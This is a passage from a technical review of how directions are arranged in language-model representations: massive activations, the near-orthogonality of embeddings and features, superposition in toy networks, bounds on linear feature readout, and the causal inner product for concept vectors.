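In many current models, a few tokens also have enormous values in a few coordinates. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes these "massive activations" as nearly constant and tied to fixed coordinates, mostly on the first token of a text or on delimiters such as full stops. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that in Llama and Qwen models, one or two early layers add these values to the residual stream, where they persist until one or a few layers near the end cancel them by adding the opposite values. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, layer 7 adds them and layers 35 and 36 cancel them.

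Position is the main trigger for massive activations. In each of the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first in the text. The same few coordinates dominate all the affected hidden states in nearly fixed proportions, so any two of these states have a cosine close to 1, whatever the words are. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, the first token's direction hardly changes after an early layer, while the other tokens gradually turn towards it.

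Models can work well without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and varied the normalisation. The largest activation in the standard design was 3,818. An extra normalisation step after each block reduced this to 520, and a function that squashes each coordinate separately reduced it to 153. Both variants predicted text at least as well as the original.

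### What subtracting the mean changes

Subtracting the average activation from every activation brings the average inner product to about zero for any set of vectors, so the spread of the cosines around zero is more informative than the average. That spread depends on the effective dimension of the centred activations, which should differ between OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B. OPT's variance is spread over thousands of directions, so most pairs of its centred activations should be close to perpendicular, unless one of those directions is far stronger than the rest. For Qwen3-8B, if two components hold 98% of the variance, the effective dimension is at most about 2, and the usual formula gives a typical cosine of 0.7 or more, positive or negative.

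The formula assumes that no small group of vectors is much longer than the others, and massive activations violate this. Suppose ordinary activations have length 10 and random directions, but one token in a hundred has a value of 1,000 in a single coordinate. That coordinate then holds about 99% of the total variance, even though ordinary activations are almost perpendicular to one another. Its mean is 10, so subtracting the mean gives every ordinary activation a value of −10 there and raises the cosine between two of them from about 0 to 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5. It is therefore better to leave out the tokens with massive activations before computing the mean.

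A similar effect may explain the count of two components in Qwen3-8B, since Holmström and colleagues measured it at layer 14, between the layer that adds the massive activations and those that cancel them. It cannot explain the average cosine of 0.99, because two randomly chosen tokens rarely both have massive activations, so ordinary activations in Qwen3 must also share a direction.

For older models, there is good evidence that centring works. Godey and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which subtracting the mean made language-model representations almost perfectly isotropic. To keep rogue dimensions from dominating, Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each coordinate, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. After standardising, cosines matched human judgements of word similarity more closely in both early and late layers. But standardising treats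 coordinates separately, so it cannot even out a dominant direction spread thinly over hundreds of them. For a newer model, Qwen3-8B, Holmström and colleagues found that removing the top two principal components from its sentence representations made the remainder much more isotropic.

Centring changes the cosines a lot but may hardly change which activations are closest to each other. Holmström and colleagues scored how often a token's five nearest neighbours came from other languages, and subtracting the mean changed a model's peak score by at most 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. For activations averaged over whole sentences, the change was as large as 0.127.

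A large shared mean μ barely interferes with reading features from activations. The read-out along a probe b is ⟨b, x⟩ = ⟨b, μ⟩ + ⟨b, x − μ⟩, so the mean adds the same constant for every input, and later weights can correct for it. Variation in a few dominant directions need not interfere either. Holmström and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify which of the ten languages an activation came from. In the middle layers of Qwen3, classifiers using the two strongest components did no better than chance. Classifiers using the remaining directions reached 96–99% accuracy, even though those directions hold only 2% of the variance and barely affect the cosine.

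### Token embeddings

Token embeddings are much closer to the popular picture of near-orthogonality. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, computed the cosines between all pairs of token embeddings in 45 open models. In most of them the cosines cluster just above zero, with a longer right tail from related tokens such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". To separate chance overlap from meaningful similarity, Guha uses the threshold ε = μ + 2σ, where μ is now the mean of the cosines and σ their standard deviation. The paper describes this threshold as a heuristic.

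ε is below 0.1 in 31 of the models and above 0.2 in the other 14. Those 14 are mostly smaller models, such as Llama 3.2 1B at 0.28, but they also include OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B at 0.23 and Gemma 7B at 0.999. Their mean cosines are typically between 0.1 and 0.9, so their embeddings share a large component, as whole activations do.

Nearly all models in the high group have tied embeddings, meaning one matrix serves as both embedding and unembedding. Guha found that when the two are separate, a token's embedding and unembedding vectors are largely orthogonal to each other, and the two sets have differently shaped cosine distributions. A single matrix used for both may not be able to keep the near-orthogonal arrangement. Tying is only part of the explanation, since a few tied models are in the low group and some untied ones are in the high group.

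Even in the low group, embeddings overlap more than random directions would. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, ε would be 2/64, or 0.031. Llama 2 7B has an ε of 0.065 and Qwen3-8B has 0.060, about twice as much. Across the 31 models, the ratio of measured ε to the random value ranges from about 1.4 to 4.5.

Guha also estimates how many nearly orthogonal directions each model has room for. A Johnson–Lindenstrauss-type formula, fitted to random vectors, gives only 277 directions for Llama 2 7B at its ε, far fewer than the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Guha concludes that training packs directions far better than chance, then fits a new formula to sets of vectors numerically optimised to minimise their largest overlap and obtains a capacity of about 40 million directions.

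This reasoning puts a fairly typical overlap, μ + 2σ, into formulas that describe the largest overlap among all pairs. If the cosines were normally distributed, about 2.3% of pairs would exceed μ + 2σ, which is some 12 million pairs for 32,000 tokens. For random vectors, ε is 2/√d, so dε² is always 4, and the first formula, k = exp(dε²/3.03), gives fewer than four directions even when the set contains 32,000 vectors. The figure of 277 is therefore no evidence that training packs embeddings better than chance, and by the paper's own measure Llama's embeddings are packed less well than random ones.

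The 40 million is not an upper limit either, because a typical overlap does not restrict the number of directions. For random directions, it depends only on the dimension. The estimate is also unstable. Guha fitted two versions of the new formula to sets of at most 32,000 vectors, and for Llama 2 7B the simpler version gives about 2 billion directions, more than 50 times as many. Guha warns that absolute capacities are unreliable and recommends them for comparing models. But a higher ε always gives a higher capacity, so Llama 2 70B has by far the highest capacity of all the models, because its embeddings overlap the most in the low group.

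### From embeddings to features

Guha hypothesizes that the tolerance for overlap among embeddings also holds for feature directions. Guha argues that embeddings, later activations and features all occupy the same space, and that every layer processes vectors in this space by taking their inner products with its weight vectors. Features with large overlaps would then interfere with each other, as embeddings would.

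In Qwen3-8B, near-orthogonality among the embeddings does not carry over to the activations that the model computes from them, even though both occupy the same space. The paper suggests measuring activations in the intermediate layers as the most direct test, and figures from Holmström and colleagues provide part of that test. The embeddings have an ε of 0.06, while hidden states at layer 14 of the base model have an average cosine of 0.99.

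That result does not show whether features are nearly orthogonal, because features can be exactly perpendicular even when the activations that contain them are almost parallel. But it removes one reason to expect embeddings and features to behave alike. An embedding is also probably a sum of several features. Guha speculates that the vectors for "cat" and "dog" both lean towards a direction for "animal". If so, their cosine depends on how many features the words share as well as on the angles between feature directions, and the cosine alone does not determine those angles. The paper acknowledges that models in the high group could also have nearly orthogonal features despite their embeddings.

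### Where near-orthogonality does hold

The vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream on different tokens are nearly orthogonal without any preprocessing. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measures this in a Llama model with 4,096 dimensions. The cosine between one layer's contribution on one token and the next layer's contribution on another token averages −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033. If the distribution is roughly normal, 99% of these pairs are within 5° of perpendicular. The standard deviation is twice what random directions in 4,096 dimensions would give, and matches random directions in about 940 dimensions. This fits the paper's finding that a layer's contributions cluster in roughly 500 to 800 dimensions. On the same token, the contributions of adjacent layers are sometimes clearly opposed, with cosines mostly between −0.15 and −0.25 in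 the cases the paper singles out.

In most large open models, the unmodified embeddings of two unrelated tokens are nearly orthogonal with high probability, if cosines up to about 0.1 count as nearly orthogonal. This is false for many small models with tied embeddings.

The usual claim, that high dimension alone makes the representations of unrelated inputs perpendicular, is false for whole activations. A weaker claim is defensible for activations from one layer, after excluding the first token and any others with massive activations, subtracting the mean of the rest and rescaling the dominant coordinates. Two activations from unrelated texts will then probably have a cosine near zero if the effective dimension is large. It may be in the hundreds or thousands in a model like OPT-6.7B. It could be much smaller in Qwen3 and SmolLM3, depending on how much of their two dominant components comes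 from a few activations with very large norms.

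## What does superposition need from near-orthogonality?

Superposition requires less near-orthogonality than the popular argument suggests. For a network to read a feature well, the other features present in the same text must barely change its read-out. This limits the inner products between probe vectors and representation vectors, especially for features that often occur together. Representation vectors don't all have to be nearly perpendicular to each other. In the first networks where researchers demonstrated superposition, some pairs pointed in exactly opposite directions.

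### Sharing dimensions in a toy network

For *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer dimensions and then restore it. The input z lists the strengths of n features. Each strength is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wz, output = ReLU(Wᵀh + β),

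where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and β holds one learned constant per feature, its bias. (The paper itself writes h = Wx and ReLU(Wᵀh + b).) The vector h has d numbers, fewer than n, and corresponds to an activation. Column wᵢ of W is the representation vector of feature i. It is also the feature's probe vector, because the second step uses the same matrix. Multiplied out, the output for feature i is

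ReLU(|wᵢ|² zᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ zⱼ + βᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other features j. If wᵢ has length 1, the first term is the correct answer, zᵢ. The cross terms are interference. Training minimises the squared difference between output and input, with each feature weighted by its importance.

Without the ReLU, representing more than d features never lowers the network's loss. For this linear case, Elhage and colleagues adapt a known formula in which the loss has two parts. One part falls as the network represents more features, and the other adds up the squared inner products of all pairs of feature directions. Once d perpendicular directions are in use, a further feature raises the second part more than it lowers the first. The network therefore represents only the d most important features.

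The ReLU makes some interference harmless. If only feature j is present, at strength 1, the output for an absent feature i is ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ + βᵢ). If the inner product is negative, the output is zero, which is correct. If the inner product is slightly positive, a slightly negative bias cancels it, but that bias also lowers the output when feature i is present.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show why overlap is worthwhile when features are sparse. Two features, z₁ and z₂, each independently equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network has only one dimension. With weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the network stores h = z₁ − z₂. ReLU(h) then recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, unless both are present, in which case h is 0 and both read as absent. The expected squared error, summed over the two features,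 is 2p². If the network instead stores the first feature perfectly and always outputs 0 for the second, the error is p, which is larger than 2p² when p is below 1/2.

Sharing is better whenever p is below one half. Dropping a feature causes error every time the feature occurs, while sharing causes error only when the two features occur together. At p = 0.01, sharing cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002. The cosine between the two directions is −1, as far from orthogonal as possible. The ReLU is essential because the best linear read-out of either feature explains only half of its variance, however small p is.

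Networks can learn such arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. With dense features, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon, where neighbouring directions have a cosine of about 0.31 and non-neighbouring ones about −0.81.

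In a larger experiment, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that features formed small groups such as opposite pairs, triangles and tetrahedra. They suggest different groups occupy perpendicular subspaces. A feature would then interfere strongly with a few others and not at all with the rest, whereas a random direction interferes weakly with almost all the others. They suspect this geometry is at least partly specific to the toy model. They state the superposition hypothesis for real networks in terms of almost orthogonal directions.

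When features share dimensions, some inputs become impossible to tell apart. Three directions in a plane at 120° to one another allow perfect recovery if only one feature is present. But if all three are present at equal strength, their vectors cancel and h is zero. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder, however complex, can distinguish this input from one with no features present.

### Interference in wider models

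Liu and colleagues studied how interference changes with width in nearly the same network. Their inputs had 1,000 or 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training term that shrinks the weights. When its sign is reversed, their version pulls every representation vector towards length 1.

Under weak superposition, the network represents roughly as many features as it has dimensions and drops the others. The loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features, so how quickly it falls with width depends on how common the rarer features are. Under strong superposition, the network represents all the features, and the loss comes from their overlaps. If only feature j is present, the error in the output for feature i is about ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩. The mean square of this error is about 1/d, where d is the width,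 both for random directions and for the best possible arrangement of many directions, so doubling the width should halve the loss.

In the runs with 10,240 features, the loss fell as 1/d raised to a power of 1.01, 1.0 or 0.89, depending on how the feature frequencies were distributed. The loss rose in proportion to the number of features present at once, but the power didn't change. When frequencies fell very steeply from common to rare features, the loss fell faster than 1/d.

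Even under strong superposition, training did not make all the vectors nearly orthogonal. The most frequent features, up to about d²/2 of them, had vectors longer than 1 and an average squared overlap close to the lowest possible value. Rarer features had shorter vectors and larger overlaps. In some runs, the average squared cosine among these rarer features was close to 1, so most of them pointed along nearly the same line.

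Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as the representation vector. Every row had a length well above zero, and the vocabulary is far larger than d, so they concluded that the models are in strong superposition. The average squared cosine between rows fell roughly as 1/d, but they call these data "quite noisy" and did not fit a line. They did fit the models' losses on four text collections, as a constant plus a term proportional to a power of 1/d. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results for the Chinchilla models.

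The first two measurements are weak evidence about what training does, because the rows of a random matrix also have non-zero length and an average squared cosine of 1/d. The fit to the losses is more informative, but other mechanisms could produce a power near 1. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which loss falls as 1/d because many parameters perform the same task with independent noise, although they consider it relevant mainly to networks with more parameters than they need. The wider models in these families are also deeper, so the fit cannot separate the effects of width and depth. Shi and colleagues conclude that the match does not identify the mechanism, and suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes with width or feature statistics.

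### Which inner products have to be small

The toy network uses one vector to write a feature and to read it. A transformer has separate weights for writing and reading, so Garg and colleagues make the representation vectors the columns of a matrix A and the probe vectors the columns of B. If z holds the feature values, the activation is f = Az and the read-outs are BᵀAz. Reading is perfect for all inputs when BᵀA is the identity matrix. The entry of BᵀA in row i and column j is ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩, so this condition does not involve the angles among the representation vectors.

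The cat and happy vectors meet this condition despite their cosine of 0.6, because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's representation vector. With two features in two dimensions, such probes exist unless the two vectors lie on the same line. When features outnumber dimensions, BᵀA cannot be the identity matrix, so some errors are unavoidable. But Garg and colleagues prove that the errors can still be small on sparse inputs, even if all the representation vectors point in nearly the same direction.

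Their construction becomes very simple if one sets aside two dimensions for it. Take nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, …, c_m, and let u and v be unit vectors perpendicular to all of them and to each other. Then define

aᵢ = cᵢ + 3u, bᵢ = cᵢ + 3v.

The terms with u and v vanish from the inner product of any probe with any representation vector, so ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ = ⟨cᵢ, cⱼ⟩ and interference is exactly as low as with the c vectors alone. But any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 9/10, an angle of 26°, and so do any two probe vectors. A feature's representation vector and its own probe have a cosine of only 1/10, an angle of 84°. Someone who measured only the angles between representation vectors might wrongly conclude that these features interfere badly.

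This arrangement is possible because the vectors have length √10. Garg and colleagues prove that if all the vectors have length close to 1 and the read-out errors are small, each probe must nearly coincide with its own representation vector, so the representation vectors of different features must be nearly orthogonal to one another. Random noise in the activation changes a read-out in proportion to the probe's length. Training may therefore favour shorter probes and nearly orthogonal features, but superposition is possible without near-orthogonality.

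### How many dimensions linear reading takes

Garg and colleagues consider inputs in which at most k of the m features are present, with strengths between −1 and 1. They ask how many dimensions are needed for every read-out to be within ε of the true value on every such input. They compare their answer with a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a list of mostly zeros from fewer measurements than the list has entries.

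| Reading method | Number of dimensions |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, exact | O(k log(m/k)) is enough |
| Linear, error below ε | O(k² log m) is enough |
| Linear, error below ε | Ω((k²/log k) log(m/k)) is necessary |

O(…) means at most a constant times the expression, and Ω(…) means at least a constant times it. For linear reading, the constants depend on ε.

The number of features, m, appears only inside a logarithm, so for a fixed k, the number of features that a layer can store and read linearly grows exponentially with d. This is a more careful version of the popular argument's third step, since it covers reading features as well as fitting their directions into a space. The main drawback of linear reading is that doubling k, the number of features present at once, roughly quadruples the dimensions needed, whereas non-linear reading needs only about twice as many.

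Exponential growth also depends on k staying fixed as m grows. Elhage and colleagues note that if each feature is present in a fixed fraction of inputs, k rises in proportion to the number of features. The compressed-sensing bound then allows the number of features to grow only linearly with d, although more features fit when they are sparser.

The proof that O(k² log m) dimensions are enough uses the random-sign vectors described earlier to both write and read features. Each vector has length exactly 1, so a feature's own term in its read-out is correct. By the tail bound for these vectors, all overlaps between different vectors are below ε/k with high probability once d exceeds a constant times k² log m/ε². At most k features are present, and each adds less than ε/k to the error, so the total error is below ε.

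The lower bound is harder to prove because A and B can be any matrices, including ones like the example with u and v, so finding two representation vectors that overlap is not enough. Garg and colleagues work with BᵀA instead. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most d. A 2003 theorem by Alon implies that a large, low-rank matrix with such a diagonal must have a sizeable entry off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues apply this to every group of m/(4k + 1) features. If d is below the bound, each group contains a pair in which one feature changes the other's read-out by more than ε/k.

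A single pair like this isn't enough to cause an error of ε, so the proof needs many pairs that affect the same probe. The proof uses a graph with a point for each feature and a line between every two features that interfere by more than ε/k. Every group of m/(4k + 1) points contains at least one line. Turán's theorem then guarantees enough lines that some probe picks up interference above ε/k from at least 2k features. At least k of these push the read-out in the same direction. An input with exactly k of those features active, all at full strength, changes the read-out by more than k × ε/k = ε, which breaks the requirement.

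Non-linear reading needs fewer dimensions because it can use the list's sparsity. One method picks the list z′ with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activation. For a suitable A, this is always the true list. But the method has to solve an optimisation problem for each input, which takes much more computation than one transformer layer does.

Adding a bias and a ReLU to a linear probe does not close the gap. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for features that are either present or absent, where the read-out only has to exceed a threshold when the feature is present. This is consistent with the toy network, in which a ReLU lets two features share one dimension, because that network may fail when both are present. The theorem applies to read-outs that must be correct for every combination of up to k features.

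Storing features is also easier than computing with them. Garg and colleagues point out that a following layer has only as many linear probes as neurons, so it cannot read exponentially many features one by one. Shi and colleagues review a related theorem, published by Adler and Shavit in 2024, about networks that compute new yes-or-no features, each present when both features in a particular input pair are present. A network design with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can handle every ordered list of such pairs only if the lists have at most about d²/log d entries. The exponential figure therefore describes how many features one layer can hold, which is probably far more than the rest of the network can compute with.

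### Worst case and typical case

The guarantee for linear reading requires very small overlaps. If 20 features are present at once and every read-out must be within 0.2 of the truth, the proof works only if all overlaps are below 0.2/20 = 0.01. Among N random directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap of any pair is about √(4 ln N / d). For a million directions, this falls to 0.01 only at about 550,000 dimensions, which is 45 times the width of GPT-3 and more than half the million dimensions needed to make them all exactly perpendicular. Choosing the directions carefully could reduce the number of dimensions needed, but not below about 9,900, by the Welch bound.

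In 4,096 dimensions, the guarantee fails. The 20 features that overlap most with a given probe have cosines of about 0.07 with it. If a text contained exactly those 20, with signs that made their overlaps add rather than cancel, the interference would be about 1.4, which is larger than the feature's own signal.

Such a text is extremely unlikely if features occur together independently of how their directions overlap. Each of the k features then adds a random amount with standard deviation 1/√d. Positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is √(k/d), which grows with √k rather than k. For k = 20 and d = 4,096, this is about 0.07, and a given read-out is off by more than 0.2 about 0.4% of the time.

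This error rate is small for one feature, but with a million features, about 4,000 read-outs are off by more than 0.2 on every input. If the network only needs to detect whether a feature is present, it can set the threshold at 0.5, seven standard deviations away, and would then classify all million features correctly on a typical input. The table compares the number of dimensions these requirements take, for a million random directions with 20 features present at full strength.

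| Requirement | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| All read-outs within 0.2, on every possible input | 550,000 |
| All read-outs within 0.2, on a typical input | 14,000 |
| All features correctly classified as present or absent, on a typical input | 2,200 |

The last two figures come from setting √(2 ln m) standard deviations equal to the permitted error, which gives d = 2k ln m/ε². Here d grows in proportion to k, whereas the theorem has k² because it guarantees a result for every input. A network trained to do well on average therefore does not need d to grow as k². Shi and colleagues also note that average accuracy can behave differently from the bound.

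The typical-case figures assume that interference is random in sign. If each of the 20 features had an overlap of +0.05 with the same probe, the errors would add up to 1.0 instead of cancelling, even though every angle would be within 3° of perpendicular. This could happen if training gave slightly similar directions to features that often occur together. A small average cosine over all pairs would not rule this out, because most pairs of features rarely occur together.

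### What nearly orthogonal directions are evidence of

Near-orthogonality, which people sometimes treat as a sign that a model uses superposition, also occurs among directions chosen at random. An untrained model's weights are random numbers, so the embeddings of 50,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions are nearly orthogonal before training, and a decoder could easily tell which token an embedding belongs to. In that narrow sense, the tokens are already in superposition, but their angles are no evidence that training has stored a large number of concepts in the same way.

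Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, tested a version of this inference. For a set of directions, they calculated the lowest average squared interference that any linear probes could achieve, with each probe scaled to give 1 for its own feature. They divided this by the theoretical minimum for any set of the same number of directions in the same number of dimensions. Some researchers had taken a ratio near 1 as evidence that training finds an efficient arrangement.

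Random directions gave ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 trained sets, most of them the decoders of published sparse autoencoders. These sets gave ratios between 1.0055 and 1.2018, and every one was further from the minimum than random directions of the same number and dimension. They also compared sparse autoencoders trained on a real model, SmolLM2-135M, with ones trained the same way on a randomly initialised copy. The autoencoders for the random copy had ratios of at most 1.0065, and those for the real model had higher ratios in all ten layers. What the model learned seems to have moved the directions away from the minimum, though this evidence comes from a single pair of models.

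Average overlap can be at its minimum even when features are impossible to tell apart. Borobia and colleagues give the example of repeating a set of perpendicular axes. Two copies of the 4,096 axes of a space make 8,192 directions, each identical to one other and exactly perpendicular to the rest. The ratio is exactly 1, but no decoder can determine which of two identical directions a feature used.

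Neurons that respond to several unrelated features are not proof of superposition either. Shi and colleagues explain that if two features have perpendicular directions at 45° to the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both features even though each feature has its own dimension. They use Prieto and colleagues' definition of superposition, which requires that every feature's direction overlap with at least one other and that a single decoder recover all the features to a stated accuracy. Near-orthogonality is not one of the conditions. To show that a model holds more features than dimensions, one would have to count more than d features that meet both conditions.

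### When large overlaps do little harm

The average interference in one read-out can be written as a sum over the other features. Suppose feature j is present in a small fraction pⱼ of inputs, always at strength 1, and features occur independently. Once a bias has removed the average, the expected squared interference in the read-out of feature i is approximately

Σ pⱼ ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩².

A large overlap with a rare feature can therefore matter less than a small overlap with a common one. If feature j occurs in one text in a million and has an inner product of 0.5 with the probe, it adds 0.00000025 to the sum. A feature that occurs in one text in a hundred and has an inner product of 0.01 adds four times as much. This fits the results from Liu and colleagues' toy networks, where the frequent features were close to the best possible spacing and the rare ones were crowded together.

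The sum describes an average, so it can be small even when errors on particular texts are serious. When the rare feature occurs, it changes the read-out by 0.5, enough to make an absent feature look half present. Whether training removes this error depends on how much it raises the loss when it happens, as well as on how often it happens. The sum also leaves out features that tend to occur together, whose interference can add up in the same direction.

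## Are the directions that stand for concepts nearly orthogonal?

Most pairs of concept directions are nearly orthogonal, but so are most pairs of random directions, so near-orthogonality reveals little about how a model organises concepts. The exceptions are more informative, because directions for concepts that are related or tend to occur in the same texts overlap far more than expected by chance. In small networks, this overlap can even help. The measured angles also depend on how researchers find the directions and which inner product they use.

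### Choosing an inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that training does not determine a unique inner product. A token's score is the inner product of the final activation x with the token's unembedding vector u. If we multiply every u by an invertible matrix A and every x by the inverse of A's transpose, the scores stay the same, but the angles between unembedding vectors can change.

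For example, let two unembedding vectors be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the activation be (2, 3), which gives scores of 2 and 3. If A keeps the first vector the same and changes the second to (1, 1), the activation becomes (2, 1). The scores are still 2 and 3, but the angle between the unembedding vectors has fallen from 90° to 45°. The training loss depends only on the scores, so it is the same for both versions.

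Park and colleagues choose an inner product based on meaning. They treat a concept as something one can change in isolation, such as male⇒female, which turns "king" into "queen". Two concepts are causally separable if one can vary them independently. English⇒French and male⇒female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable. They define a causal inner product as one that makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal.

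Here too, each concept W has a probe vector b_W and a representation vector a_W. If W is the change from male to female, b_W points from the unembedding of "king" to that of "queen", and its inner product with the activation x gives the log-odds of "queen" over "king", up to scale. Adding a_W to x makes the female word more likely without changing any concept separable from W. So ⟨b_Z, a_W⟩ must be 0 for each separable concept Z, which is the condition for reading features without interference. This condition doesn't determine the angle between b_W and b_Z, which the causal inner product sets to 90°.

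The version that Park and colleagues use is

⟨b, b′⟩_C = bᵀ Σ⁻¹ b′,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. It rests on an assumption about words. If you pick a word at random from the vocabulary and learn that it is French, you learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. So the quantities ⟨a_W, u⟩ and ⟨a_Z, u⟩ should be uncorrelated for a random token, which means a_WᵀΣa_Z = 0. Under this inner product a_W = Σ⁻¹b_W, and substituting gives b_WᵀΣ⁻¹b_Z = 0. Two concepts are therefore orthogonal in the causal sense exactly when they are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Other inner products also satisfy the conditions, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for preferring this one, which has the simplest form.

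Using this inner product is equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors (rescaling the space so that they vary equally in all directions) and then taking ordinary cosines. This can change the result a lot. Suppose unembedding vectors have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and two concepts have the probe vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98, but their causal inner product is 100/100 − 1/1 = 0.

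Park and colleagues tested the idea on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts. Most came from a published set of word analogies, four were pairs of languages, and one contrasted common words with rarer synonyms. They estimated each concept's direction by averaging the difference between the two words' vectors across its word pairs. For every concept except thing⇒part, the differences for individual pairs aligned with the average of the other pairs much better than differences between random words did.

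Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. The concepts that overlapped were mainly related ones. Ten verb forms overlapped with one another, as did the language pairs. Capitalisation also overlapped with every language pair except French⇒Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that French⇒Spanish is an exception because French and Spanish have similar rules for capitals, while English and German each have their own.

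Ordinary cosines often make sense too, even though the training loss does not favour them. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation based on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. In their mathematical model, a text fixes some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open, and the next token settles all of them. If the text fixes a concept, the network has to push the probability of every token with the wrong value towards zero. This is like training a classifier, which gradient descent is known to drive towards one particular direction. For a simplified version of the problem, Jiang and colleagues prove that the differences between "yes" and "no" tokens for a concept all become parallel, whatever the other concepts are. They also argue that gradient descent can make independent concepts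 almost orthogonal under the ordinary inner product.

### Parents, children and siblings

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the causal inner product to concepts that contain other concepts, as "animal" contains "mammal" and "bird". If a vector stands for "animal" and nothing else, adding it to the final activation should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. All animal words must therefore have the same inner product with the vector. With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have an inner product of 0 with it.

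The theory therefore makes the vector for "animal" orthogonal to the step from "animal" to "mammal", meaning the difference between the two concepts' vectors. It does not make the vectors for "animal" and "mammal" themselves orthogonal. Suppose the animal vector has length 1, and the steps to "mammal" and "bird" also have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The vectors for "animal" and "mammal" are then 45° apart. Those for "mammal" and "bird" are 60° apart (a cosine of 0.5) because they share the animal vector.

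Park and colleagues tested this with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Their main model was Gemma-2B, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words. The remaining words projected onto the vector about as strongly as the theory requires, and random words had projections near zero. As predicted, the cosine between a parent concept's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to 0. The result also held for verbs, and for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B. It failed for Gemma when they used the ordinary inner product.

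They also added the direction plant⇒animal to the final activation. On average, this raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. But the standard deviation across word pairs was 1.2, so for many individual pairs the odds went up or down by a factor of three or more. At the last layer, this test is another measurement of angles, because adding a vector changes the log-odds between two words by its inner product with the difference between their unembedding vectors, whatever the text is.

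### How much of this is chance?

Critics objected in an online exchange that high-dimensional geometry and whitening would produce these right angles in any model. They obtained similar plots from made-up categories of unrelated objects and from an untrained unembedding matrix. Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and pointed to several that the team had since added.

The definition of whitening explains this effect. Let the rows of a matrix G be the whitened, centred unembedding vectors of N tokens in d dimensions. Whitening means that GᵀG is N times the identity matrix, so the sum of all squared inner products between tokens is tr((GᵀG)²) = N²d, whatever the original vectors were. If the whitened vectors have about equal length, the average squared cosine between two different tokens is therefore at the Welch floor. With Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens,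 the typical cosine is 0.022, the same as for random directions. Whitening guarantees this average for any unembedding matrix, trained or not, although particular groups of tokens can still overlap strongly.

When the token vectors are nearly orthogonal, any nested pair of word sets will show the predicted pattern, even if the sets are arbitrary. Park and colleagues demonstrate this with the set {dog, sandwich, running} inside the larger set {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}. Suppose the six word vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and each concept's vector is the average over its words. The inner product of the two averages is 3 × (1/3) × (1/6) = 1/6. The squared length of the larger set's average is 6 × (1/36), which is also 1/6, so the difference between the averages is orthogonal to the larger set's average.

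One of the new baselines replaced the parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine was then far from 0, and Park takes this as evidence that high dimension alone does not explain the result. But this baseline gives a negative cosine by construction. If r is the random concept's vector and c is a child's vector of the same length, perpendicular to r, the cosine between c − r and r is −0.71, because c − r contains −r. The baseline does show that parent and child vectors are not perpendicular to each other. It can't show whether the result comes from meaning or from set inclusion, since a random concept usually doesn't contain the child's words.

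A better control shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words. This broke the link between the vectors and the words' meanings, but each child concept's words were still a subset of its parent's. Park and colleagues then repeated the estimates with an independent 70% sample of words for each concept, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's.

| Unembedding vectors | Words used for each concept | Cosine between the parent and the step to its child |
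|---|---|---|
| Original | All | Near 0 |
| Shuffled | All | Near 0 |
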